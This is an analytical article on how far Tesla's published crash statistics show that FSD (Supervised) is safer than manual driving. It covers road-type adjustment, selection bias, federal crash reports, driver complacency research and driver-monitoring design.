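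To eliminate FSD's advantage over manually driven Teslas, a longer window would have to reclassify about 1,050 crashes from manual driving to FSD, more than the 830 already attributed to FSD. That seems unlikely. Lost data has little effect on the ratio if it is equally common in both modes, but it could seriously distort a count of deaths. At the 2013 national rate, about 48 deaths would be expected over the 4.4 billion FSD miles behind the February figures, so ten missing fatal crashes would make a large difference to the comparison.

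Koopman concluded that the flaws were so pervasive that "we can conclude nothing useful" about FSD's practical safety. That is close to right for the comparison with American drivers, where one choice of definition changes the result by a factor of three. It is too strong for Tesla's crash counting, where the plausible errors are smaller than the gap in crash rates. FSD may not be the cause of that gap, however, because drivers choose when to switch it on.

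All of this depends on Tesla reporting its totals honestly, and outsiders cannot check them. Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who has published peer-reviewed studies of Autopilot, told Hawkins that he puts "very little faith in these numbers" because of what he called Tesla's past deceptions.

### The federal crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has also required Tesla and other companies to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was engaged within 30 seconds of impact. These include crashes involving an airbag deployment, a death, a hospitalization, or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* also lists tow-aways. The federal reports should therefore include pedestrian collisions that Tesla's sensors miss, if the company learns of them.

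| | Vehicle Safety Report | Standing General Order |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla systems covered | FSD (Supervised) | FSD (Supervised) and Autopilot |
| Time since the system was active | 5 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Collision with a pedestrian, no airbag | Usually not counted | Reportable |
| Miles driven | Totals for each type of driving | None |
| Public detail | Totals only | One entry per crash, with most details redacted |

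The federal count of airbag crashes seems to be smaller than Tesla's, although it should be larger because it uses a longer window and includes an extra system. Motorhead counts 950 Tesla driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployments in the federal data for January to September 2026, and its growth rates imply about 350 in the same months of 2025. Tesla's November 2025 report had 715 major collisions with FSD alone, apparently over about a year, so nine months should account for more than 500. Canadian crashes and seat-belt pretensioners may explain some of the difference. Tesla may also have failed to report some crashes to NHTSA or reported them late, which the agency was already investigating when Koopman wrote.

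Tesla's redactions make the discrepancy hard to resolve. The company withholds nearly every detail of these crashes as confidential business information, including the software version, so the public can't tell FSD crashes from Autopilot crashes. Until 2026 it also withheld every description of its robotaxi crashes, although Electrek reported that other operators described theirs in detail. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) found 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in the reports for July 2026. Four were fatal, and none of the four had been publicly linked to Autopilot or FSD.

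The record figure of 236 does not show that the system became more dangerous, because its use also grew. Tesla's customers drove about 20 million miles a day with FSD in early 2026, according to Drive Tesla Canada, and about twice that by August. In a statement quoted by REM on an owners' forum, in *fsd total miles driven safety stats website launched*, Tesla says that its cars report crashes automatically, while manufacturers with less connected cars often learn of a crash only when a customer tells them or sues. That difference is a good reason not to rank companies by their number of reports, but it doesn't help anyone work out Tesla's own crash rate.

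In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to close these gaps. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), repeats the objections about tow-aways, vehicle age, the five-second rule and lost data. It cites Reuters and Koopman for most of them, so it is not independent evidence for them. The letter adds questions about whether NHTSA had ever evaluated Tesla's safety claims or requested the data behind them, and why it allows the redactions. The senators also want companies to report miles driven, the number of vehicles, road types and the method behind any public safety claim.

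NHTSA has described the order as an early-warning system for defects, not a way to compare companies. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) also describes the order's main purpose as finding defects and enforcing recalls. A single report of a car driving into a stopped fire engine can serve that purpose without mileage data. Calculating a crash rate requires mileage, and the only mileage figures available for FSD are Tesla's own.

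## Choosing a fair comparison

Manually driven Teslas have more than twice as many major collisions per mile as Teslas using FSD (Supervised), but the two groups of miles also differ in ways other than who is steering. An ideal baseline would be the same trips in the same cars with the same drivers and FSD switched off. Nobody has that data, so analysts choose a similar group and correct for the differences they can measure. A confounder is a difference that affects the crash rate and is correlated with using FSD.

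Road type can skew a comparison of collision rates. In North America in 2025, manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 0.21 major collisions per million miles on highways and 1.00 on local access roads. People use FSD disproportionately on highways, so if FSD were exactly as safe as those manual drivers on every type of road, its overall collision rate would still be 22 percent lower than theirs.

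### Cars, drivers and places

"Any new car is dramatically safer than a 12-year-old car," Phil Koopman told Reuters. According to Tesla's evidence dashboard, the company's early Model S and Model X cars, which lack active safety features, had 189 major collisions in 161 million manually driven miles in 2025. On the same mix of roads, manually driven Teslas with those features had 56 percent fewer major collisions per mile. Some of that gap may come from the drivers, since people who drive a ten-year-old Model S probably differ from people who buy a new Model Y.

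Tesla uses the early cars to represent the average American vehicle. FSD had 79 percent fewer major collisions than those cars on the same roads, but newer Teslas that people drove themselves also had most of that reduction.

The same problem affects Tesla's claim that FSD could save more than 32,000 American lives a year. According to Reuters, the estimate assumes that Teslas with FSD replace every vehicle in the country, including freight trucks and motorcycles, and that each is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces.

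Location affects crash rates about as much as the car does. On each type of road, European customers driving Teslas with active safety features had 38 to 45 percent fewer major collisions per mile than their North American counterparts. Compared with European manual driving, FSD in North America has a 30 percent advantage before adjusting for road type and a 12 percent advantage after, but no advantage on highways. Waymo's researchers account for location by calculating separate human crash rates for each urban area, and for freeways and surface streets within it (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025).

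### Goodall's adjustment of the Autopilot figures

Tesla's quarterly reports from July 2018 to March 2021 implied that cars using Autopilot, the company's older system, crashed 43 percent less often per mile than cars with only active safety features on. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) found that the difference shrank to 10 percent when adjusted for freeway driving.

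Tesla had not published crashes by road type, so Goodall took the missing numbers from two other studies. One, from MIT, followed 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour accounted for 93 percent of the Autopilot miles but 30 percent of the manual miles. The other study recorded about 3,500 American drivers in their own cars between 2012 and 2014. Their crash rate per mile was 2.01 times as high off freeways as on freeways.

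If the freeway crash rate is 1, the rates expected from road choice alone are

Autopilot: 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07

Manual: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71

The first is 0.63 times the second, so Autopilot would have appeared 37 percent safer even if it had made no difference to safety. Dividing Tesla's reported ratio of 0.57 by 0.63 gives 0.91, which is close to Goodall's result.

The result depends heavily on the ratio of 2.01, which covers all crashes serious enough to report to the police. For airbag crashes alone, the same drivers had a ratio of 0.9, based on only about nine crashes. Using that ratio makes Autopilot 47 percent safer than manual driving. Tesla's 2025 data for manual driving give a ratio of 3.5, which makes Autopilot about a third more dangerous. This last figure is not a fair measure of Autopilot, because Tesla's "highway" category is narrower than roads with a speed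 limit of 55 mph or more. But the range is wide enough that Goodall's 10 percent is best read as a rough estimate.

*Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology* (Lennox, Scully and colleagues, 2024), a review from the consultancy Exponent, applied the same method to later Tesla reports. It found that the crash rate with Autopilot was about a fifth lower at the start of the period, and that the gap then widened. The two results do not come from quite the same data, because Tesla had by then revised its old figures and changed the categories (Goodall, *A Note on Tesla’s Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, 2023).

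Goodall also considered age, because teenagers and very old drivers crash more than others. Goodall used a survey of 424 Tesla owners to estimate how their ages differed from those of American drivers generally. Adjusting for age would raise Tesla's reported crash rates by 11 percent. Comparisons with the general public should include this adjustment, but it would matter within Tesla's own fleet only if FSD users and other owners differed in age.

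### The North American figures

Tesla's dashboard now has the breakdown that Goodall lacked. The table covers major collisions from January to October 2025. The FSD figures are for cars with the Hardware 4 computer, and the manual figures are for all Teslas with active safety features. Arterials are main through roads, and urban collectors are the busier streets within towns.

| Road type | FSD miles (millions) | FSD collisions | Manual miles (millions) | Manual collisions | Manual rate per million miles | Expected FSD collisions at the manual rate | Rate ratio |
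|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1,206 | 142 | 11,409 | 2,430 | 0.213 | 257 | 0.55 |
| Arterial | 201 | 29 | 2,511 | 1,153 | 0.459 | 92 | 0.31 |
| Urban collector | 423 | 162 | 8,258 | 6,275 | 0.760 | 321 | 0.50 |
| Local access | 82 | 49 | 2,812 | 2,810 | 0.999 | 82 | 0.60 |
| All roads | 1,912 | 382 | 24,990 | 12,668 | 0.507 | 752 | 0.51 |

The crude comparison uses only the totals. FSD had 382 major collisions in 1,912 million miles, or 0.200 per million miles, and manual driving had 0.507 per million miles. The rate ratio is 0.39, so the FSD rate was 61 percent lower.

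We can adjust for road type by multiplying FSD's miles on each type of road by the manual collision rate there. On highways that gives 1,206 × 0.213 = 257 collisions. The four road types add up to 752 collisions, the number manual drivers would have had over FSD's miles at their usual rates. FSD had 382, a ratio of 382 / 752 = 0.51, so the reduction after adjustment is 49 percent. Allowing only for chance, the ratio could be between about 0.46 and 0.56.

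The crude comparison suggests that FSD avoided 587 collisions. The adjusted one suggests 370, so road choice accounts for more than a third of the apparent benefit.

Using either group's mix of roads as the standard gives a similar ratio. Applying FSD's collision rates to the manual drivers' mix gives 0.52. For minor collisions, the adjustment raises the ratio from 0.39 to 0.47.

The adjusted ratio depends on the number of road categories. With only two, highway and non-highway, it would be 0.48. That split misses a difference within the non-highway miles, where local access roads, the most dangerous type, made up 12 percent of FSD's driving and 21 percent of manual driving. Four categories correct for this, but each still mixes easy and difficult streets. If people use FSD on the easier ones, a finer breakdown would raise the ratio again.

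### The European customers

Tesla's figures for European customers cover the Netherlands, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium from April 10 to August 24, 2026. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 12 collisions in 102.1 million kilometres with FSD and 627 in 1,295.7 million kilometres of manual driving with active safety features. The counts probably include minor collisions, because the manual rate is nearly three times the rate of major collisions among Tesla's European customers in 2025. Tesla's headline figure, 4.1 times fewer collisions, is a rate ratio of 0.24.

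Highways made up 64 percent of the FSD kilometres and 45 percent of the manual ones. Manual drivers had 137 collisions in 578.1 million highway kilometres and 490 in 717.6 million on other roads. At those rates, FSD's kilometres would have produced

65.5 × 137/578.1 + 36.6 × 490/717.6 = 15.5 + 25.0 = 40.5 collisions

The adjusted ratio is 12 / 40.5 = 0.30, or 3.4 times fewer collisions. With only 12 events, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.52. This excludes equal collision rates on this mix of roads, but the true advantage could be from about twofold to more than sixfold. The estimate also depends on the two-way road split, which in North America gave FSD a slightly better result than the four-way split.

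*Europe* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the headline figure had been 5.2 a month earlier and 3.5 in June, when only the Netherlands had enough data to report. The ranges in the table allow for chance but not for road type.

| Data up to | FSD kilometres (millions) | FSD collisions | Tesla's headline | Range that chance allows | After road adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 5 (Netherlands only) | 23.6 | 3 | 3.5 times fewer | 1.2 to 17 | No road data |
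| July 26 | 65.7 | 6 | 5.2 times fewer | 2.4 to 14 | 4.3 |
| August 24 | 102.1 | 12 | 4.1 times fewer | 2.4 to 8.0 | 3.4 |

The fall from 5.2 to 4.1 is not good evidence that FSD got worse. FSD had six collisions in the first 65.7 million kilometres and six in the next 36.4 million. If its underlying rate had stayed the same, six or more of the 12 collisions would still have fallen in the later period about 23 percent of the time. The whole fall came from highways, where FSD's collision count went from zero to three. Without those three collisions, the August headline figure would have been 5.5. On other roads, FSD's advantage stayed at about 2.8 times.

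The highway figure for July had even weaker support. *Tesla Says FSD Supervised Is 5.2x Safer Than Manual Driving in EU* (Thai, 2026) reports that Tesla claimed an 8.5-fold advantage there, although FSD had no highway collisions, which makes the ratio undefined. Counting one collision instead of none would give about that figure. By the rule of three, zero observed collisions are compatible with up to 3.0 expected collisions. Manual drivers would have had 8.6 over the same distance, so a sounder claim was that FSD had at least 2.9 times fewer collisions. By August the highway figure had dropped to 5.1.

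Collision counts without distances are even less useful. A German headline about Belgium, Matta's *150 vs. 1*, compared 150 collisions in manually driven Teslas on non-highway roads with one in a Tesla using FSD. Across the five countries, people drove about 20 times as far manually as with FSD on such roads, so if both were equally safe, we would expect about 20 manual collisions for every one with FSD.

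According to Thai, Tesla counts both groups only from the date each country approved FSD. This sensibly keeps the previous winter's manual crashes out of the baseline. It also means the FSD record contains no European winter.

### Choosing when to engage

Tesla lists four things that its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for:

- traffic density and congestion
- weather and the state of the road surface
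- time of day and lighting
- the complexity of the situation, such as unprotected turns, merges in heavy traffic and construction zones

The company says that these factors could influence when people engage FSD, and that readers should treat the results as associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment". The caveat is fair, but the list omits differences between drivers and between cars. People who pay for FSD may be more or less careful than other owners. The manual baseline also includes Teslas with older computers, while the FSD group does not.

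The four items matter because the driver decides when the system is on. Reuters cites research showing that motorists often avoid using driver-assistance systems in complicated traffic where the technology feels unsafe. Tesla's user manual also warns that low light, rain, snow, direct sun and fog can significantly degrade FSD's performance. An owner who heeds that warning will drive manually through a snowstorm, and any crash will count against manual driving.

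Selection can also happen in the middle of a trip. Suppose a driver takes over as the car approaches a chaotic construction zone and hits a barrier 20 seconds later. Under Tesla's five-second rule, that crash counts as manual driving, even if the driver took over because FSD could not cope. The comparison could also understate FSD's benefit, for example if tired people switch it on for the drive home at night, which would make its miles more dangerous than average.

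A short calculation shows how strong such an effect would have to be. Suppose a condition multiplies the collision rate by k and makes up a share p_M of manual miles and p_F of FSD miles. Even if FSD makes no difference to safety, this condition produces a rate ratio of

[1 + p_F(k − 1)] / [1 + p_M(k − 1)]

Dividing FSD's road-adjusted ratio of 0.51 by this number removes the effect. The inputs below are invented because Tesla has not published the real ones.

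| Increase in collision rate | Share of manual miles | Share of FSD miles | FSD's ratio after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 20% | 10% | 0.53 |
| 3 times | 20% | 5% | 0.65 |
| 6 times | 20% | None | 1.0 |

Ordinary differences in rain or darkness would probably not change the comparison much. For one condition to explain the whole gap, it would have to make a fifth of manual miles six times as dangerous as the rest, and drivers would have to keep FSD off for all of those miles, which seems unlikely. But several moderate effects multiply, so three that each produced a ratio of 0.9 would raise FSD's ratio from 0.51 to 0.70.

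One of Tesla's studies suggests that selection can be strong. For lane changes in October and November 2025, the company compared FSD with manual driving only in Hardware 4 cars whose owners had opted in to FSD, a better-matched baseline than the whole fleet. The cars had 8 minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes with FSD and 528 in 106 million manual ones, so the rate was 99 percent lower with FSD. In the fleet-wide data, the reduction in minor highway collisions was 52 percent. Better software alone is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference. These owners left 61 percent of their highway lane changes to FSD, and the ones they made themselves may often have been sudden or awkward.

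### Designs that would do better

Researchers could avoid the problem by comparing cars with access to FSD to similar cars without it, counting every collision over every mile whether or not FSD was on. If drivers merely used FSD on easier miles and it made those miles no safer, their remaining manual miles would be harder than average and the two groups would have the same overall collision rate. The method also needs no five-second rule, because it counts every crash regardless of whether FSD or the human was driving.

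The drawback is that the effect gets diluted. If FSD's true rate ratio is r and it drives the miles on which a share s of collisions would otherwise happen, the ratio for all miles is

1 − s(1 − r)

With r = 0.5 and s = 0.4, the overall ratio is 0.8. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, detecting a 20 percent reduction in major collisions takes about 244 million miles of driving, which Tesla's fleet covers in a few days. It takes somewhat more if researchers must also estimate the baseline.

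Buyers of FSD may still differ from other owners, but Tesla could solve that by offering a free trial to randomly chosen owners. It could then compare everyone who received the offer, whether or not they used it, with everyone who was not offered the trial. Apart from the offer, the two groups would differ only by chance.

A staggered introduction can serve as a natural version of this experiment. According to Alvarez, FSD reached the Netherlands first, on April 10. Lithuania and Estonia followed in the second half of May, and Denmark and Belgium in the second week of June. Researchers could measure how the collision rate of all Teslas changed in each country after approval, and subtract the change over the same weeks in countries still waiting. That would remove fixed differences between countries and seasonal effects common to them. But the first months contain too little data. FSD drove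 only 7 percent of the kilometres in the five countries, so even a ratio of 0.30 would lower the total number of collisions by about 4 percent, and chance can easily move a total of 639 by 8 percent.

Tesla's North American tables allow a rough check along these lines. Between 2024 and 2025, FSD's share of the miles in the tables rose from 2 to 7 percent. If FSD had only taken over the safest miles, the manual collision rate should have risen by about 2 percent. Instead it fell by 2.6 percent after adjustment for road type, with a margin of error of about 3 points. This counts against selection explaining everything, but it is far from conclusive, because newer cars joining the fleet could have lowered the manual rate, and the tables omit FSD miles in cars with older computers.

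Comparing the same drivers' crash rates before and after they get FSD would control for age, skill and temperament, as long as the count included all their miles. Researchers would need a comparison group over the same months, because weather and traffic change. They would also have to watch for people who subscribe after a bad crash. These drivers would probably have fewer crashes the following year even without FSD, because the crash was partly bad luck that is unlikely to recur.

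Tesla does not control insurance claims data, which can include injuries to pedestrians and damage too slight to trigger a car's crash sensors. Lennox and colleagues review four studies by the Highway Loss Data Institute, an American insurance research group, that compared claims for cars with and without Level 2 systems. Cars with Tesla's Autopilot or with BMW's or Audi's system had significantly fewer claims of at least one type, while the results for Nissan were inconclusive. The studies date from 2017 to 2022, before FSD became an end-to-end system, so they cover simpler systems.

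The institute measured claims per insured vehicle year, which does not account for distance driven. People who find driving less tiring with FSD may drive more, so their claims per year could rise even if their crashes per mile fell. An insurer with odometer readings could correct for this. Tesla could run such a study itself, since it has its own insurance business and mileage records.

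## Separating the software from the driver who supervises it

Even a randomised trial of FSD (Supervised) would measure the network and the supervising driver together. If the car steers towards a kerb and the driver pulls it back, no crash is recorded. A low crash rate could therefore come from a network that rarely makes dangerous mistakes or from drivers who catch nearly all of them.

### A three-factor model

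The system causes a crash when the network makes a hazardous failure (an error that could cause a crash if nobody corrected it), the driver misses it, and the car then hits something. The last step is not certain, since the lane that the car drifts into may be empty. So

system-caused crashes per mile = h × m × c

where h is the number of hazardous failures per mile, m is the chance that the driver misses one, and c is the chance that an uncorrected failure ends in a crash.

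Suppose the network fails once every 1,000 miles, the driver misses 1 failure in 500, and 1 uncorrected failure in 10 ends in a crash. Then

1/1,000 × 1/500 × 1/10 = 1/5,000,000

These inputs are invented, but one crash per 5 million miles is close to the rate of major collisions that Tesla reports for FSD. With no driver, m is 1, and the same network would crash once every 10,000 miles. Compared with Tesla's figure for the American average, one major collision per 660,000 miles, the supervised car would look almost eight times safer, even though the network alone would crash 66 times as often.

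Suppose a new release makes failures ten times rarer. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year now sees about one failure a year instead of one a month. If drivers relax and miss 1 failure in 50, the crash rate is still one per 5 million miles. The table extends the example, keeping c at 1/10.

| Miles per hazardous failure | Failures the driver misses | Miles per crash with a driver | Miles per crash without one |
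|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 5,000 | 5 million | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 5 million | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 50 | 5 million | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 5 | 5 million | 1 million |

Every row would produce the same published crash rate.

The same ambiguity affects Tesla's real figures. On North American highways, FSD had 0.43 minor collisions per million miles in 2024 and 0.40 in 2025, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On each of the other road types, the rate fell by about 40 percent. Perhaps the software barely improved on highways, or perhaps it improved and drivers paid less attention. Other road users may also cause most of the remaining highway collisions. Tesla counts collisions caused by other road users, but the model leaves them out.

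### Failures that are hard to catch

The share of failures that drivers miss can rise even if they stay just as attentive. Suppose that 990 of every 1,000 failures develop slowly and drivers miss 1 in 1,000 of those, while the other 10 are sudden and drivers miss 1 in 10. Drivers then miss about 1 in 500 of all failures. If a new version eliminates all the slow failures, drivers miss 1 in 10 of those that remain. The network fails a hundred times less often, but the crash rate only halves, because half of the missed failures were sudden.

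If the software is about to run a red light at 45 miles per hour, the supervising driver has about two seconds to intervene. At that speed, a car that brakes gently, at 3 m/s², has to start about 67 metres before the stop line, while one that brakes hard, at 8 m/s², can start at about 25 metres. Between those two points, a driver who expects the car to stop has to notice that it isn't slowing down, decide that it won't, and press the pedal.

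In 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that ran red lights or drove against the direction of traffic with FSD engaged. Its opening summary lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, and 23 injuries. One question is whether there was "prior warning or adequate time for the driver to respond" (quoted in Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*). The agency told Tesla that it would also assess whether FSD adequately indicates to drivers what it is about to do (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025).

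### Data that would separate the factors

To estimate h, a company has to count both the failures that drivers corrected and those they missed. It can start with takeover records, but drivers also take over for convenience, and experienced ones may act before it is clear whether the network would have failed. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) describes a study of 26 safety drivers, who supervise test vehicles for a living. They had learned to steer, brake or take over early to cope with the software's defects.

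To estimate c, engineers can replay each takeover in a simulator without the driver's correction and count how often the car hits something. The estimate is only as accurate as the simulated behaviour of other road users.

The chance of a miss, m, is the hardest to measure. A missed failure that ends harmlessly leaves neither a takeover nor a crash in the records, so somebody would have to find it on video. Researchers can stage failures on a test track or in a simulator, but to show that drivers miss fewer than 1 in 500, they would need about 1,500 staged failures with no misses, by the rule of three. They would also need many drivers, because only the first failure each driver faces is a real surprise.

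Tesla's cars already have cameras that track where drivers are looking. As a first step, Tesla could use them to publish collisions and miles separately for when drivers' eyes were on the road and when they were off it. A much higher collision rate with eyes off the road would suggest that attentive drivers prevent many crashes. The comparison would need adjusting for traffic and road type, since people probably look away more when the driving is easy.

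### What automation does to attention

Automation complacency is the tendency to watch a machine less closely because it usually works. Laboratory studies of vigilance suggest why it is hard to avoid. In 1948 Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15 percent in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did. A driver supervising a network that rarely fails is in a similar position, although a swerving car is easier to notice than a tool in a cluttered image.

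In the field study *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT filmed 29 Boston-area drivers in real traffic. Each driver used a Volvo for four weeks. The car had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that controls speed and keeps the car in its lane. The researchers measured how much of the time drivers were handling phones, controls, food or other objects. They split the drivers into three groups because Volvo updated the software twice during the study.

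| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it at first, but more distracted by the second fortnight. That fits the idea that complacency grows with experience, but their later figures come from only 1.6 hours of driving with the system. Group C supplied far more data and was distracted from the start. Its training had emphasised the system's benefits, while the other groups had heard more about its limits.

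Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, spent a month following 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot. Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the car issued 3,858 reminders for drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, about one every three miles. By the fourth week, brief reminders were 26 percent more frequent per mile than in the first, but reminders that escalated to louder warnings were 64 percent less frequent. Drivers had learned how long they could do something else before the car warned them. They also looked away from the road more around the time of the reminders.

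This does not necessarily mean they became more dangerous. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* points out that crash risk rises with the length of a lapse in attention, so frequent short lapses could be safer than a few long ones. But if lapses become frequent enough, the moments of attention between them are of little use.

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* examined where drivers looked just before and after 290 occasions when they switched Autopilot off on highways. Their glances away from the road were longer with the system on than with it off. None of these takeovers was an emergency, so the data don't show whether the drivers would have caught a hazardous failure.

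All these field studies used simpler systems than today's FSD. FSD makes turns and handles traffic lights, so its drivers have more kinds of error to watch for. TechSpot reported in August 2026 that some owners use it for 95 percent of their trips. *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger* (Cannon, 2026), published the same month, describes a 1,000-mile evaluation by the firm AMCI Testing. The evaluators concluded that smooth driving in fair conditions makes people less vigilant, so they fail to step in when the system makes a sudden mistake. This judgement by experienced testers agrees with the field studies, but it does not provide a miss rate.

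Complacency has apparently not cancelled out the benefits of FSD. In Tesla's 2025 data, supervised cars had about half as many major collisions as manually driven ones after adjustment for road type. Unless selection explains the whole gap, h × m × c is still small, even if m has grown.

### Tesla's evidence that drivers stay alert

Tesla disputes that FSD makes drivers complacent, and its European evidence dashboard includes three studies of driver attention. In one, cabin cameras tracked where drivers looked during the five seconds before 28,307 lane changes in Europe, 16,013 of them with FSD. Before moving left, 92.4 percent of drivers using FSD made at least one relevant check, compared with 90.7 percent of manual drivers. Before moving right, the figures were 91.8 and 81.4 percent. Tesla calls this "strong evidence against overreliance or complacency".

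However, the drivers were operating Tesla's engineering vehicles. Watching the system was their job, and they presumably knew the company was recording them. Tesla says demonstration drives by people without this training gave consistent results, but a demonstration is very different from a commute an owner has made many times.

The test was also easy to pass. A single glance at a side mirror, side window, rearview mirror or the central screen counted as a check, even though the screen also shows the map and the music. Five seconds before the lane change, between 21 and 26 percent of drivers were already looking at one of these places. Suppose drivers always looked there 23 percent of the time, in random glances lasting an average of one second. The chance of at least one such glance within five seconds would be

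1 − 0.77 × e^(−5 × 0.23/0.77) = 0.83

so 83 percent would pass without paying any special attention to the lane change. Some of those early glances were probably preparation for the manoeuvre, which would make this estimate too high. Even so, a score of 92 percent is weak evidence of careful supervision.

Another study covers 513 million lane changes by FSD in North America over two months in late 2025. In 2.5 percent of them, or about 13 million, the car had warned the driver about inattention in the seven seconds before the manoeuvre. More importantly, the number of warnings depends on how strict the monitor is, and a car that never warned anyone would score zero even if its drivers were inattentive.

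The fatigue study compares highway driving with and without FSD in North America:

| | Miles | Fatigue events | Events per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD (Supervised) | 1,575,803 | 701 | 0.44 |
| Manual with active safety features | 2,053,356 | 2,744 | 1.34 |

The rate ratio is 0.33, with a 95 percent interval of 0.31 to 0.36. FSD could plausibly have this effect, because it takes over tiring work and warns drivers who look away. But the study covers only about 0.1 percent of FSD's highway miles that year and 0.02 percent of manual highway miles, and Tesla does not explain how it chose them. One person nodding off repeatedly could also produce several events, in which case the true interval is wider.

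The way Tesla detects fatigue may also favour FSD. The company says its drowsiness warning uses the cabin camera to identify "fatigued driving patterns". If those patterns include drifting within the lane, FSD would hide them by steering for the driver. Selection could bias the result in either direction, since tired people may switch FSD on for help or leave it off because they don't trust themselves to supervise it. Measuring fatigue also misses distraction, such as when an alert driver reads a text message.

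### How strictly the car watches the driver

A driver-monitoring system is meant to keep m low by checking for signs of attention. Early Autopilot relied on a sensor that detected the driver's turning force on the steering wheel, which was a poor substitute for measuring attention. In the study by Mueller and colleagues, drivers already had a hand on the wheel when about half of the brief reminders began, and in 126 cases they stopped a reminder by nudging the wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

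FSD now also uses a cabin camera. Tesla says warnings escalate to "Take Over Immediately", after which the car slows to a stop if the driver does not respond. Five violations can lead to a suspension from FSD, according to EVXL's *Elon Musk Says Tesla FSD Allows Texting While Driving Despite 49-State Ban* (2025).

Tesla has changed its driver monitoring over time. The camera gave warnings to anyone wearing sunglasses until version 12.5.4 fixed this in September 2024, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD attention monitoring system also checks for handheld devices*. In December 2025 an owner asked Elon Musk whether version 14.2.1 allowed texting at the wheel, and he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" (Fortune, 2025). Texting while driving was illegal in 49 states. Teslarati's *We tested Tesla Full Self-Driving’s ability to let you text and drive* (2025) describes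 an informal test in which the car allowed phone use in light traffic but warned the driver to watch the road in heavy congestion.

This approach has some merit, because constant warnings may teach people to ignore them, and attention matters most where hazards are common. But the car relies on its own perception of the traffic to set how closely the driver must check that perception. If it fails to detect a stopped lorry, it may also allow the driver to look at a phone because the road appears clear.

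Even a small amount of phone use could have a large effect. Suppose drivers miss 1 failure in 500 when watching the road and 1 in 20 when texting. If they text for 5 percent of their miles, the average becomes

0.95 × 1/500 + 0.05 × 1/20 = 0.0044

or 1 in 227, and system-caused crashes more than double. The network would have to fail less than half as often just to keep the crash rate level. Anyone comparing two versions of FSD therefore needs to know whether Tesla changed the monitoring along with the driving software.

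Other design choices affect whether drivers are willing to step in. Some systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering, while others switch off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners. Those whose cars allowed shared steering were 40 to 48 percent less likely to say they would keep driving hands-free when the traffic or road became unnerving. One explanation is that people hesitate to intervene if they have to switch the system back on every time. However, the survey measured stated intentions rather than behavior, and the difference may partly reflect the kinds of drivers each brand attracts.

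### Who is responsible for a missed failure?

Tesla argues that the product is the software and its supervising driver together, and that safety comes from the network, the monitoring, the driver's training and the driver's ability to take over. This is the right view for a pedestrian crossing the road, because what matters to them is whether the car hits them. If the software and driver together hit fewer people than drivers do alone, the combination is safer.

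The critics' main complaint is about who is held responsible. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that drivers remain legally and morally responsible for a system even though they lack the information, training or control to manage its risks. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 idea of the "irony of automation". Automation takes over the routine work but leaves its failures to a person who is out of practice and has little to do in between. They also cite Widen and Koopman, who call supervised driving an "awkward middle" because neither negligence law nor product liability law clearly divides responsibility between the human and the computer.

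Tesla can fairly reply that it tells drivers to pay attention and that some choose not to. A driver who defeats the monitor to watch a film deserves much of the blame. But predictable inattention is also a property of the design. If Tesla counts drivers' successful corrections towards the safety of its product, it can't consistently treat every missed correction as the driver's fault alone. In 2025 a Miami jury found Autopilot partly responsible for a fatal crash and ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, according to Osmonbekov.

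Tesla's marketing weakens its position further because it affects how much people trust the system. The company dropped the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe after Germany called it misleading, but kept it in the United States, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*. In July 2026 it posted a video of a 93-year-old woman who uses FSD to visit her family. Brian White, a personal injury lawyer, told Osmonbekov that the older people who would benefit most are "often the ones least able to supervise".

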